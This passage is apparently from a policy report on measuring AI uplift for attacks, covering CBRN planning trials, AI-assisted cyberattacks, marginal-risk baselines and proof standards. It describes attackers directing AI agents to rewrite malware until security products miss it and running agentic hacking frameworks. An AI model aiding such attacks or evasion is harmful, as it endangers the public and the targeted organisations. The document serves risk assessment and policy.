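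Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend first writing down who the attacker is, what they want and what they can afford. Those choices determine what counts as success. If the attacker wants to cause a public disturbance, researchers might record only whether participants can finish the work with poor equipment. If the attacker needs a certain amount of a toxin, researchers should measure how much of a harmless substitute participants produce. A trial simulating a poor, unskilled loner also shouldn't give participants expensive machines.

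### The threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a framework for trials of attack planning, together with the Amazon study that applied it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They divide the question of whether a model provides uplift into criteria that researchers set before the trial.

The first criterion sets how much relevant education participants may have. Biology participants must have passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology, but not finished a life sciences degree. The nuclear group had no minimum, because introductory courses teach little that would help with a weapon. The team invited more than 7,000 people to find its 527 participants.

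A plan also had to cover the main stages of an attack, from obtaining materials to avoiding capture, and aim for at least 100 casualties. The nuclear plans instead covered acquiring weapons material and smuggling it across a border.

The remaining criteria concern the model. Its help must make plans materially better than public tools allow. Its instructions must be as good as an expert teacher's and specific enough to act on, and the resulting plans must have a high enough chance of success. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as established only if a model meets all four conditions.

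To measure the improvement, Gupta and colleagues divided participants into three groups. One group spent six hours planning with only the internet, then returned for four hours to revise their plans with the model. A second group planned without the model and did not return. A third had the model from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two shows whether the model helps people create a plan, which the paper calls generative uplift. Comparing the first group's plans before and after revision is meant to show whether the model helps people improve a plan, called revisionist uplift.

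In the second comparison, nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from four more hours of work. A control group that revised its plans with only the internet would have shown how much.

At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security graded each plan. The technical experts scored each stage for accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success, while the others estimated the chance that the authorities would stop the attacker. When two graders disagreed widely, another joined them. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people created plans and when they revised them.

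| Type of attack | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instructions | Estimated chance of carrying out the attack (limit) | Estimated chance of at least 100 casualties (limit) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) | Yes |
| Nuclear (smuggling material) | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed | No |

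These results are for the model before Amazon added the safeguards that brought it back under the limits. The chemical result is the most useful for judging demonstrations. Experts thought more than two-thirds of the model-assisted chemical plans contained expert-level instructions, yet the model did not materially improve the plans overall. If a red-teamer had shown officials one of those instructions, it would have been accurate and frightening, but it made no material difference by the study's own test.

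That test is strict, however. A model that helped people start from scratch but did nothing for those who already had a plan would not count as providing material uplift. In the chemical trial, the model improved the non-scientific side of existing plans by an amount close to the limit. The strict rule reduces false alarms, but an official more worried about missed dangers might reasonably act on either kind of improvement.

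The limits on the chance of success are harder to defend. Gupta and colleagues took them mostly from a database of past plots. Attackers used a chemical agent in 214 of 387 chemical plots, which gives the 55% limit, but only 3 of 42 radiological plots reached that stage, which gives 7%. The graders' estimates don't seem to be on the same scale as this history. They gave chemical plans an 11% chance of being carried out, far below the historical rate, but also an 11% chance of causing at least 100 casualties, far above the historical rate for that many casualties. Past attackers often had smaller aims, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison between plans written with and without the model is better evidence, because the same kind of expert graded both.

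### What a graded plan leaves untested

The Amazon study is realistic about two of the five features, skill and resources, because its participants resembled one plausible kind of attacker and had to plan within a small budget. It is less realistic about the other three because the participants were role-playing, had only hours, and could not choose the weapon or the target, whereas a real attacker might have chosen easier ones.

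Nobody can responsibly test whether such a plan works, and the gap between planning and laboratory work can be wide. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticises companies' tests for leaving out physical obstacles. It concludes that the tests show the danger is plausible but don't provide strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon.

Grading a plan stage by stage can also hide how likely it is to fail overall. The Amazon graders judged each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. If each of five stages graded this way has a 60% chance of success, the whole plan has only about an 8% chance. The graders avoided this problem by also estimating the overall chance separately.

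Judging attackers by their written plans can also make them look less capable than they are. Someone whose first attempt fails can describe the problem to the model and try again, and a plan written in one day doesn't show how much that would help. Researchers can test this kind of troubleshooting through safe laboratory work or, for cyberattacks, on simulated networks. Neither method can show whether an attacker would obtain dangerous materials without attracting attention.

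### Novices or skilled attackers?

Researchers disagree about which attackers to imitate. Those who favour imitating novices point out that novices far outnumber skilled attackers, so even a small increase in their abilities could produce many new attackers. Gupta and colleagues add that most company safety frameworks address whether a model would enable people who could not otherwise pose a threat. Anthropic, for instance, strengthened Claude Opus 4's safeguards out of concern about people with a basic scientific education.

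The argument for testing skilled people is that they are closer to success. They know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit from a better model before novices do. Some past attackers were also highly trained. Members with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If regulators wait for novices to succeed in a trial, skilled people may have been getting dangerous help for some time.

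Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for excluding skilled people. The first is that skilled people can already plan an attack without a model. But someone who knows how to do most of a task may still be unable to finish it, and a model might supply the missing step. The second is that including experts would make it hard to separate their existing ability from the model's help. That would be a problem if researchers compared experts who had the model with novices who didn't, but they could compare experts who had the model with experts who didn't. They could also have each expert do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, in random order.

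The disagreement depends largely on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a country has 200,000 trained biologists and 100 million adults with no training in biology. If one in a million people in each group attempted a mass attack each year, there would be 100 attempts by novices every year and one by a biologist every five years.

| Group | Attempts per year | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model | Extra successful attacks per year |
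|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, if the model helps a little | 100 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Novices, if laboratory work still stops nearly all of them | 100 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Trained biologists | 0.2 | 10% | 30% | 0.04 |

If the model gives novices a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the novices account for two and a half times as many extra attacks as the biologists. If it gives them a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the biologists account for four times as many as the novices. Even in the first case, the biologists would be the greater danger if their successful attacks typically did more than two and a half times as much damage as the novices' did.

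The figures also rest on the assumption that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. This is clearly wrong for biologists whose governments order them to build weapons. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, argued in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that because Russia, China and North Korea still develop biological weapons, only trusted researchers should have access to the most capable models.

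A practical reason to test skilled people as well is that the trial can be much smaller. In this example, novices become the larger danger once the model gives them a success rate above 0.04%. No trial could detect a rate that low, since even if every participant failed, researchers would need about 7,500 novices with the model to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. With about 60 biologists in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 10% to 30%. Finding that many willing experts would be hard but possible. For biology, a sensible first step would be a controlled laboratory trial with people who have some training, since no one seems to have published one.

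The choice of attacker also affects which safeguards a developer needs. A classifier that blocks basic instructions may stop a novice but not hinder an expert, who needs help only with an obscure detail. Checking users' credentials keeps novices out, but it would probably have admitted the researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

### Cyberattacks with AI tools in late 2026

Records of misuse show what attackers do when nobody has recruited them or told them which tools to use. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally intended for red teams that direct an AI model through the successive steps of an attack. The attackers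 ran them with cheap open-weight models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reports that attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The frameworks were noisy, which made them easy to detect, but they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale.

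An ordinary uplift study could miss the help AI gives by letting an attacker reach more targets. Suppose a criminal breaks into one in every 100 networks they attack, with or without AI. A trial on one network would find no uplift. But if AI lets them attack 1,000 networks a month instead of 50, they will average ten victims a month instead of one every two months. Cybersecurity trials should therefore measure how many targets an attacker can handle, as well as how often they succeed.

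On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement bodies. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a Trump administration order requires agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The FBI did not say who the attackers were or which US agencies they had targeted.

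The FBI's main example was ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing networks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, says that attackers were misusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July, although people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on October 8. By late November, the count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet had reached 8,427, about 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it does show that a takedown can achieve little once people have copies.

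### Developers' threat reports

AI companies can read what attackers asked their models to do, which government agencies usually can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was run by an espionage group that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until the products no longer detected it.

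Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The same attacker also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The speed of these attacks supports that view, although experienced criminals ran some of them.

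The report also includes five biological cases. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the users were researchers and that Anthropic banned their accounts. They had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, according to McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. This doesn't prove they wanted a weapon, and Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines as well as more dangerous pathogens.

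These cases still support testing with skilled people. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported Anthropic's explanation that safeguards on some of its 2025 models were aimed mostly at novices because the models were too weak to help sophisticated users with dangerous research. If Anthropic underestimated the models, its safeguards were weakest against the people most able to use their help.

Outsiders can check little of what Anthropic reports about misuse. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, since Anthropic controls the conversations and chose which cases to publish. It may also benefit from appearing vigilant and from the impression that its models are powerful. Microsoft had described the same method of stealing data in July, which helps to confirm the espionage campaign but not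 how much Claude contributed to it.

Anthropic measures uplift in these cases by how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Unlike an uplift trial, a real attack has no control group, so investigators can see that a criminal used Claude but have to guess what the same person would have done with another model or without one.

### Attribution, delay and rare disasters

Even good evidence of misuse may not show which model was used. Attackers can run the same framework on different models, and the FBI didn't name any in its announcement. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates stole their victims' credentials for AI services and used one set for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such an attacker initially looks like a paying customer to the company providing the model. The use of open-weight models is even harder to trace. An official could use the NCSC and FBI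 warnings to justify urgent spending on defence, but neither is a reason to withdraw a particular model.

Evidence of misuse also arrives late. On November 3, the NCSC warned of a possible surge in cyber incidents. AI was helping to find a growing number of software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may concern slightly different things, but investigators may well need two months to recognise a trend.

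By the time such evidence appears, developers have often released a better model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse it found of either was a covert attempt to copy a model's abilities. But Fable 5 had been public for only about two months when the reporting period ended, so this is weak evidence that its safeguards will hold. In November, the NCSC found attackers using familiar methods. A week later, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. An official who relied only on the record of attacks would have underestimated what attackers might soon be able to do.

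Watching for misuse and then tightening safeguards can work for fraud and ordinary hacking, but not for rare catastrophes. If a model doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 2%, a year without an attack would be 98% likely with the model and 99% likely without it, so a quiet year would be almost no evidence that the model was safe. Even ten quiet years would be only slightly less likely with the model (82%) than without it (90%).

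Gupta and colleagues had this problem when they set their limits for biological attacks. None of the 89 past plots in their database had caused 100 casualties, so they had to base the limit on the four that caused at least ten. For harms this rare, the most useful records are of people who tried and failed, or whom a developer stopped early. Anthropic's five biological cases may be such records, but government specialists would need to see the underlying conversations to judge whether the users were planning an attack or doing legitimate research.

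## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Anyone deciding whether to release an AI model has to ask what future attackers would do without it. The usual approach is to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds over a baseline. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on the baseline chosen, and a series of releases that each look safe can add up to a large increase in risk.

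### The formula

To estimate marginal risk, an analyst divides attackers into groups, multiplies three quantities for each group and adds up the results:

marginal risk = sum over all groups of (number of attempts × change in chance of success × harm per success)

The number of attempts depends on how many people want to do harm, which nobody knows well. The change in the chance of success is uplift expressed as a difference, and an uplift study can measure it. The harm per success may be money, injuries or deaths. Including it allows common small crimes and rare catastrophes to be added together, although someone has to judge how they compare.

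Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks a year with a newly released model, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The 50 successes cost $50 million, but most of that loss would have occurred anyway:

| What the attackers would otherwise use | Attacks per year | Chance of success without the release | Chance of success with the release | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
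| A rival AI model | 900 | 4.5% | 5% | 4.5 |
| No AI | 100 | 1% | 5% | 4 |

The release adds 8.5 successful attacks a year, so the marginal risk is $8.5 million a year. People who would otherwise use the rival model make nine-tenths of the attacks, but each attack adds very little to the marginal risk because the rival is nearly as good. The few attackers who would otherwise have had no AI add almost as much in total.

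This version of the formula assumes that the release changes only the chance of success. If the release only lets criminals attack more targets, with the same chance of success each time, the formula gives zero even though the number of victims rises. The analyst must instead calculate attempts × chance × harm twice, with and without the release, and subtract. The result can be negative if the release makes people safer, for example because defenders use the new model to repair their software faster than attackers can exploit it.

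### Kapoor and colleagues' six steps

The idea entered the debate over AI releases mainly through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open-weight models, and they adapted their method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps, which they tried out on two kinds of misuse:

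| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already produce such images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
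| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Non-experts can now make images of specific people, and there are real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can act against distribution |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in them | People will go on misusing models already released |

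Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for finding software flaws and considerable for fake images. The first conclusion needs revisiting because the evidence at step four has changed. By November 2026, Britain's NCSC was reporting that attackers ran automated hacking frameworks on cheap open-weight models. A later reader can use the sixth step to see which assumption to check.

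Kapoor's team applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but none could show by itself that open-weight models had increased the risk to society. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

The best recent trials, such as Active Site's and Amazon's, do well on the fourth step. But neither estimated the number of extra attacks, which would have required guessing how many people would try.

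Even a complete analysis would not settle a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### One test result, five baselines

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done it earlier and more often. Whether GPT-5.5's result is alarming depends on what the model is compared with.

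| Baseline | What attackers supposedly have without GPT-5.5 | How much GPT-5.5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | Search engines and ordinary hacking tools | A great deal for novices; for experts, mainly time |
| Models of a fixed past date | The models of late 2023, for example | A great deal, since those models could not manage so long an attack |
| The developer's previous model | GPT-5.4 | The difference between the two models' success rates |
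| Competitors' models | Mythos Preview | Nothing, since Mythos Preview succeeded more often |
| Open-weight models | The best model anyone can download | A great deal, unless a downloadable model can already do it |

The comparison with Mythos Preview is misleading because Anthropic had given that model only to selected organisations, so an ordinary criminal could not have switched to it. A competitor's model belongs in the baseline only if the attackers in question can get it, and it should be assessed with the safeguards they would face.

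If the question is whether blocking a release would prevent harm, the right baseline is what each group of attackers would use instead. That may be a search engine for one group and an open-weight model for another, and it can change over time. If a rival is going to release an equally capable model in three months, blocking this one prevents at most three months of extra attacks.

A fixed baseline instead measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world since a given date. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call a baseline without modern AI "pre-AI" and one that includes the most dangerous models already available "post-AI". They found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they meant. If a company reports "no significant marginal risk" without naming its baseline, readers can't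 tell which comparison it made.

### The case for marginal risk

Blocking something that is freely available elsewhere burdens every legitimate user and protects nobody, because attackers can use the alternative. Cody makes this argument against the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, so he thinks the order did little for national security while giving OpenAI an advantage and depriving defenders of a strong tool. Before the shutdown, the organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities with Mythos. Anthropic's replication of the Amazon results on weaker models also supports his argument.

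Marginal risk is also easier to study than total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that catastrophes are too rare to give good estimates of their absolute probability, but that researchers can compare two models or two groups of people directly.

The argument depends on the alternative being equivalent. Cody writes that "the same broad capability" remained available, but he also reports that Mythos Preview succeeded more often than GPT-5.5. If an attacker succeeds three times as often with the better model, withdrawing that model could prevent many attacks even though the weaker one remains. Ten attempts are too few to establish how large the difference is, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

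### How small steps accumulate

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the yearly risk by no more than 10% over the models already available. If each release raises it by the full 10%, the yearly risk after ten releases is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its starting level, although the regulator never approved an increase of more than 10% at a time. After 25 releases, it is nearly 11 times its starting level.

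*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps. Three releases that each add 3.2% to the risk have the same effect as one that adds 10%. Competition makes the risk grow faster. In the post's example, ten companies each add 1% in a month, for a total of about 10%. At that rate, the risk would more than triple in a year.

Uplift studies would not catch 10% increases in risk from one model to the next. Even the Active Site trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably. Researchers would need about 18,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase over the success rate of that trial's control group. A developer could honestly report "no significant uplift over the previous model" ten times in a row while the risk more than doubled.

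The arithmetic leaves out improvements in defence, such as those that made Log4Shell easy to detect. If defenders reduced the risk by 9% between releases, total risk would stay roughly level. Such a reduction is plausible for software but much less so for biological weapons.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises against treating every detectable increase in risk as intolerable. Developers would have a reason to run insensitive tests if a small positive result could block a release. The paper recommends responding to small increases with further testing and better safeguards, and reserving the strictest response for substantial ones. This is sensible as long as someone tracks how much the small increases add up to.

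### When each developer cites the others

Risk can accumulate when each release adds a little. In a worse case, the total is high even though no developer adds any. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, attackers need only one of them, and either model with weak safeguards would lead to 100 successful attacks a year. If both companies released their models with weak safeguards, the total would still be 100, so neither release would add any attacks given that the other model was available.

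| Company A's safeguards | Company B's safeguards | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0 |
| Strong | Weak | 100 |
| Weak | Strong | 100 |
| Weak | Weak | 100 |

Once B has weak safeguards, A adds no risk by weakening its own. B can then argue that strengthening its safeguards would prevent no attacks, because A's are weak too. Both companies have calculated their marginal risk correctly, but together they are allowing 100 attacks that they could have prevented.

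Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway, but some courts would hold all five operators liable. Williams and colleagues also doubt that an aircraft company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more people.

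Several AI companies have nonetheless written comparisons of this kind into their safety policies. Of the 13 organisations that had published such policies by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication:

| Company | Policy in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
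| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might adjust its security levels if a model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
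| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

In 2023, Anthropic limited the option to an "extreme emergency" and promised to consult the government first. It broadened the clause in October 2024, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would be small. The new wording also committed the company to acknowledging the overall risk and urging the US government to act.

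OpenAI attached more conditions. It had to confirm rigorously that the other system existed, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents the circular case, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other. But all the others could still lower their protections to just above the least careful company's.

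Meta's definition is the most permissive when read literally. If two models can each enable the same attack, the attack would still occur if either one were unavailable, so neither is critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

A company that wants to use such a clause properly has to establish that the other model is as dangerous as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Developers find it hard to establish how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, for example, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Comparing safeguards is harder still, because companies keep some of them secret and a developer under commercial pressure may be too ready to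 believe that a rival is careless.

The third depends on attackers knowing about the riskier model and being able to switch to it easily. Many people know only the best-known products, and running a large open-weight model takes equipment and skill. The two models must also be no more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, since one model may be strong where the other is weak.

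Marginal-risk reasoning hardly works for accidents. If one chatbot already gives dangerous medical advice, a second that does the same will still harm its own users.

### Fixed baselines, caps and rules for open weights

One way to stop small increases in risk from accumulating is to keep the baseline fixed. If a regulator compared every model with the tools of 2023 and set the limit at a doubling of risk, the eighth release in the series of 10% steps would exceed it. But every later release would exceed it too, including a model weaker than ones already free to download. Blocking that model would protect nobody, and regulators considered marginal risk in order to avoid such decisions. Researchers would also struggle to find a control group that works as people did in 2023.

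A fixed baseline is therefore better for deciding when the whole industry needs stronger safeguards than for judging a single model. Similarly, Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Capping the total risk from all models would be the most logical solution, but it is hard to carry out. Any estimate of that total would be far less certain than a comparison between two models, and someone would have to divide the allowance among developers. Suppose the cap is 100 extra attacks a year and five existing models account for 19 each, or 95 in total. A sixth model that would add six attacks exceeds the cap, although it is much safer than any of the other five. Making the existing developers reduce their share would be better, but that requires authority over all of them, including those abroad,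 and it can't be done to weights that people have already downloaded. For now, an estimate of total risk is more useful as a warning than as a rule for individual releases.

Regulators could more easily change how they express the limit. A 10% limit permits larger increases as the total risk grows. In the series above, the first release adds 0.1 times the original risk and the tenth adds about 0.24 times. A limit stated as a fixed amount of extra expected harm would stop the later releases. Small increases could still accumulate under it, but linearly rather than exponentially.

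The case for a special rule is strongest for open-weight models, because each release permanently changes the baseline for everyone else. Attackers gain an alternative that nobody can withdraw, and other developers gain a reason to relax their own safeguards. A risk calculation that covers only the model's own users misses both effects. Raman and colleagues argue that a developer should never justify an open-weight release by comparing it with earlier open-weight releases, which they call "a slippery slope". They suggest leaving a wide margin, such as a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

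Tse and colleagues also want lower capability thresholds for open weights, but they base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them gets lighter testing. This saves effort on models that add little risk. However, the best closed models keep improving, so a model that counts as "well below" them next year may be more dangerous than one that received a full audit this year. The comparison is also unfair to closed models with good safeguards, since an attacker may not be able to get the same help from them. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the threshold should move, and their scheme depends on developers carrying out those reviews.

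The case against a strict rule is that open weights have large benefits, including for defenders who need to run a model on their own machines. A strict rule in one country would also have little effect if developers elsewhere released equivalent models. Still, the rule matters most for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of ability, because its developer can't argue that attackers already have one.

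### The foreign-availability test

US export-control law has contained a version of this reasoning for almost 50 years. From 1949, the United States and its allies restricted the commercial products with military uses that could be sold to the Soviet bloc. American exporters complained that this was pointless when buyers could get the same goods elsewhere. In 1977 Congress told the president not to control goods that were available elsewhere unless national security required it.

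The current rules are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department responsible for export controls. An exporter who wants a national-security control lifted has to submit evidence on four criteria:

| Criterion | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country in question makes the item or can obtain it from a third country |
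| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough of the item to make the US control ineffective |
| Comparable quality | The item matches the American one in function, performance, service life and other relevant respects |

If an item meets all four criteria, the Commerce Department lifts the control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign-policy reason not to. The president can overrule a finding on national-security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign supply. That requirement partly addresses the circular case, because the government has to try to change the baseline as well as cite it.

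Under the rules, an exporter who has been refused a licence can ask for a review of that one sale. The procedure is not meant to undo a control through a series of small sales that together supply everything the buyer needs, so officials have to consider the combined effect of such approvals.

The test was slow in its early years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and completed nine. Two of the nine led to the removal of controls on saws for cutting silicon wafers and on a type of infrared detector. In three more, the department decided that the existing rules did not require a licence, and in the other four it found no foreign availability. The completed cases took 16 months on average, although Congress had expected 90 days.

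GAO blamed the difficulty of obtaining evidence and the Commerce Department's reluctance to overrule the Defense Department. Defense officials often disputed findings that an item was available abroad, but had never disputed a finding that it was unavailable there. They had little reason to, since they would be blamed for a dangerous export but not for a lost sale.

A later case went better. In July 2014 an industry association claimed that China was making its own plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into computer chips. According to the Federal Register notice (2015), American officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a factory that used one of its machines. They found the machines met all four criteria, and the government published its decision in February 2015, less than seven months after the claim. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014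 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) eased the licensing rules.

This reasoning still appears in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its statement of policy says that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally "less effective" and that the government should use them only to protect specific national interests.

Applied to Fable 5, the test would have excluded the best-known comparison, GPT-5.5, because it comes from an American company and so isn't a foreign source, however easily an attacker could use it. Among the models that Anthropic says reproduced the Amazon results, only the Chinese Kimi K2.7 would count. It was clearly available, and supply wouldn't be limited because anyone can copy the file, although the computers needed to run it may be scarce. The dispute would have been about comparable quality. Kimi could match Fable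 5 on the tasks in the Amazon report, but officials were worried about the much greater abilities of Mythos 5, and nobody has shown that Kimi could match those.

Under the four criteria, both sides would at least have had to argue about the same evidence. But the procedure is too slow for AI. Even the etching case took longer than the gap between the launch of Mythos in April 2026 and the release of its successor's public version in June, and a model assessed over 16 months would probably be obsolete before the decision.

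## Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. Under the foreign-availability rules, the exporter has this burden, because the export control stays in place without evidence of a foreign supply. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to support a decision.

The burden and standard of proof can be set separately. Suppose a country sets the standard at 90% confidence. An untested model stays off the market if developers must show that it is safe, but goes on sale if officials must show that it is dangerous.

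### A rule for the standard

How strong the evidence should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a release would lead to serious harm that blocking it would prevent. Let H be the cost of that harm, and B the benefit people lose if the release is blocked. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it costs B, so blocking is the better choice when

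p × H > B, or equivalently p > B ÷ H

The probability of a serious attack required to justify a permanent ban is the benefit lost divided by the harm. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a closed model is worth $100 million a month more to its users than the next-best model and will be obsolete in 20 months, so a ban would cost them $2 billion. If an attack would cost $10 billion, after which the developer would switch the model off, the required probability is 20%. If the model were open-weight, nobody could switch it off and attackers would carry out four such attacks, so the harm would be $40 billion and the required probability would be 5%.

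| Decision | Benefit lost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a closed model for 30 days | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Ban a closed model permanently | $2 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
| Delay an open-weight release for 30 days | $0.1 billion | $40 billion | 0.25% |
| Refuse an open-weight release permanently | $2 billion | $40 billion | 5% |

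An official who put the probability at 3% should order a hold but not a ban. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that many legal rules, including prohibitions, can be restated as minimum likelihood ratios. If officials initially put the probability at 0.5%, a finding with a likelihood ratio of about 2 would justify the hold, while the ban would require about 50.

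The probability in the rule is the probability of harm, which can be much lower than the probability that a demonstration is genuine. If an official is 80% sure that a bypass exposes a dangerous ability but sees only a 1 in 40 chance that anyone would use it for a serious attack, the probability of harm is 2%.

The 1% figure for holding a closed model also assumes that officials use the 30 days to investigate, find any danger and then keep a dangerous model offline. If nobody investigates, the hold removes only one month of risk out of 20. With the attack equally likely in any month, that prevents $0.5 billion of expected harm for every $10 billion at stake, and the required probability rises to 20%, the same as for a ban.

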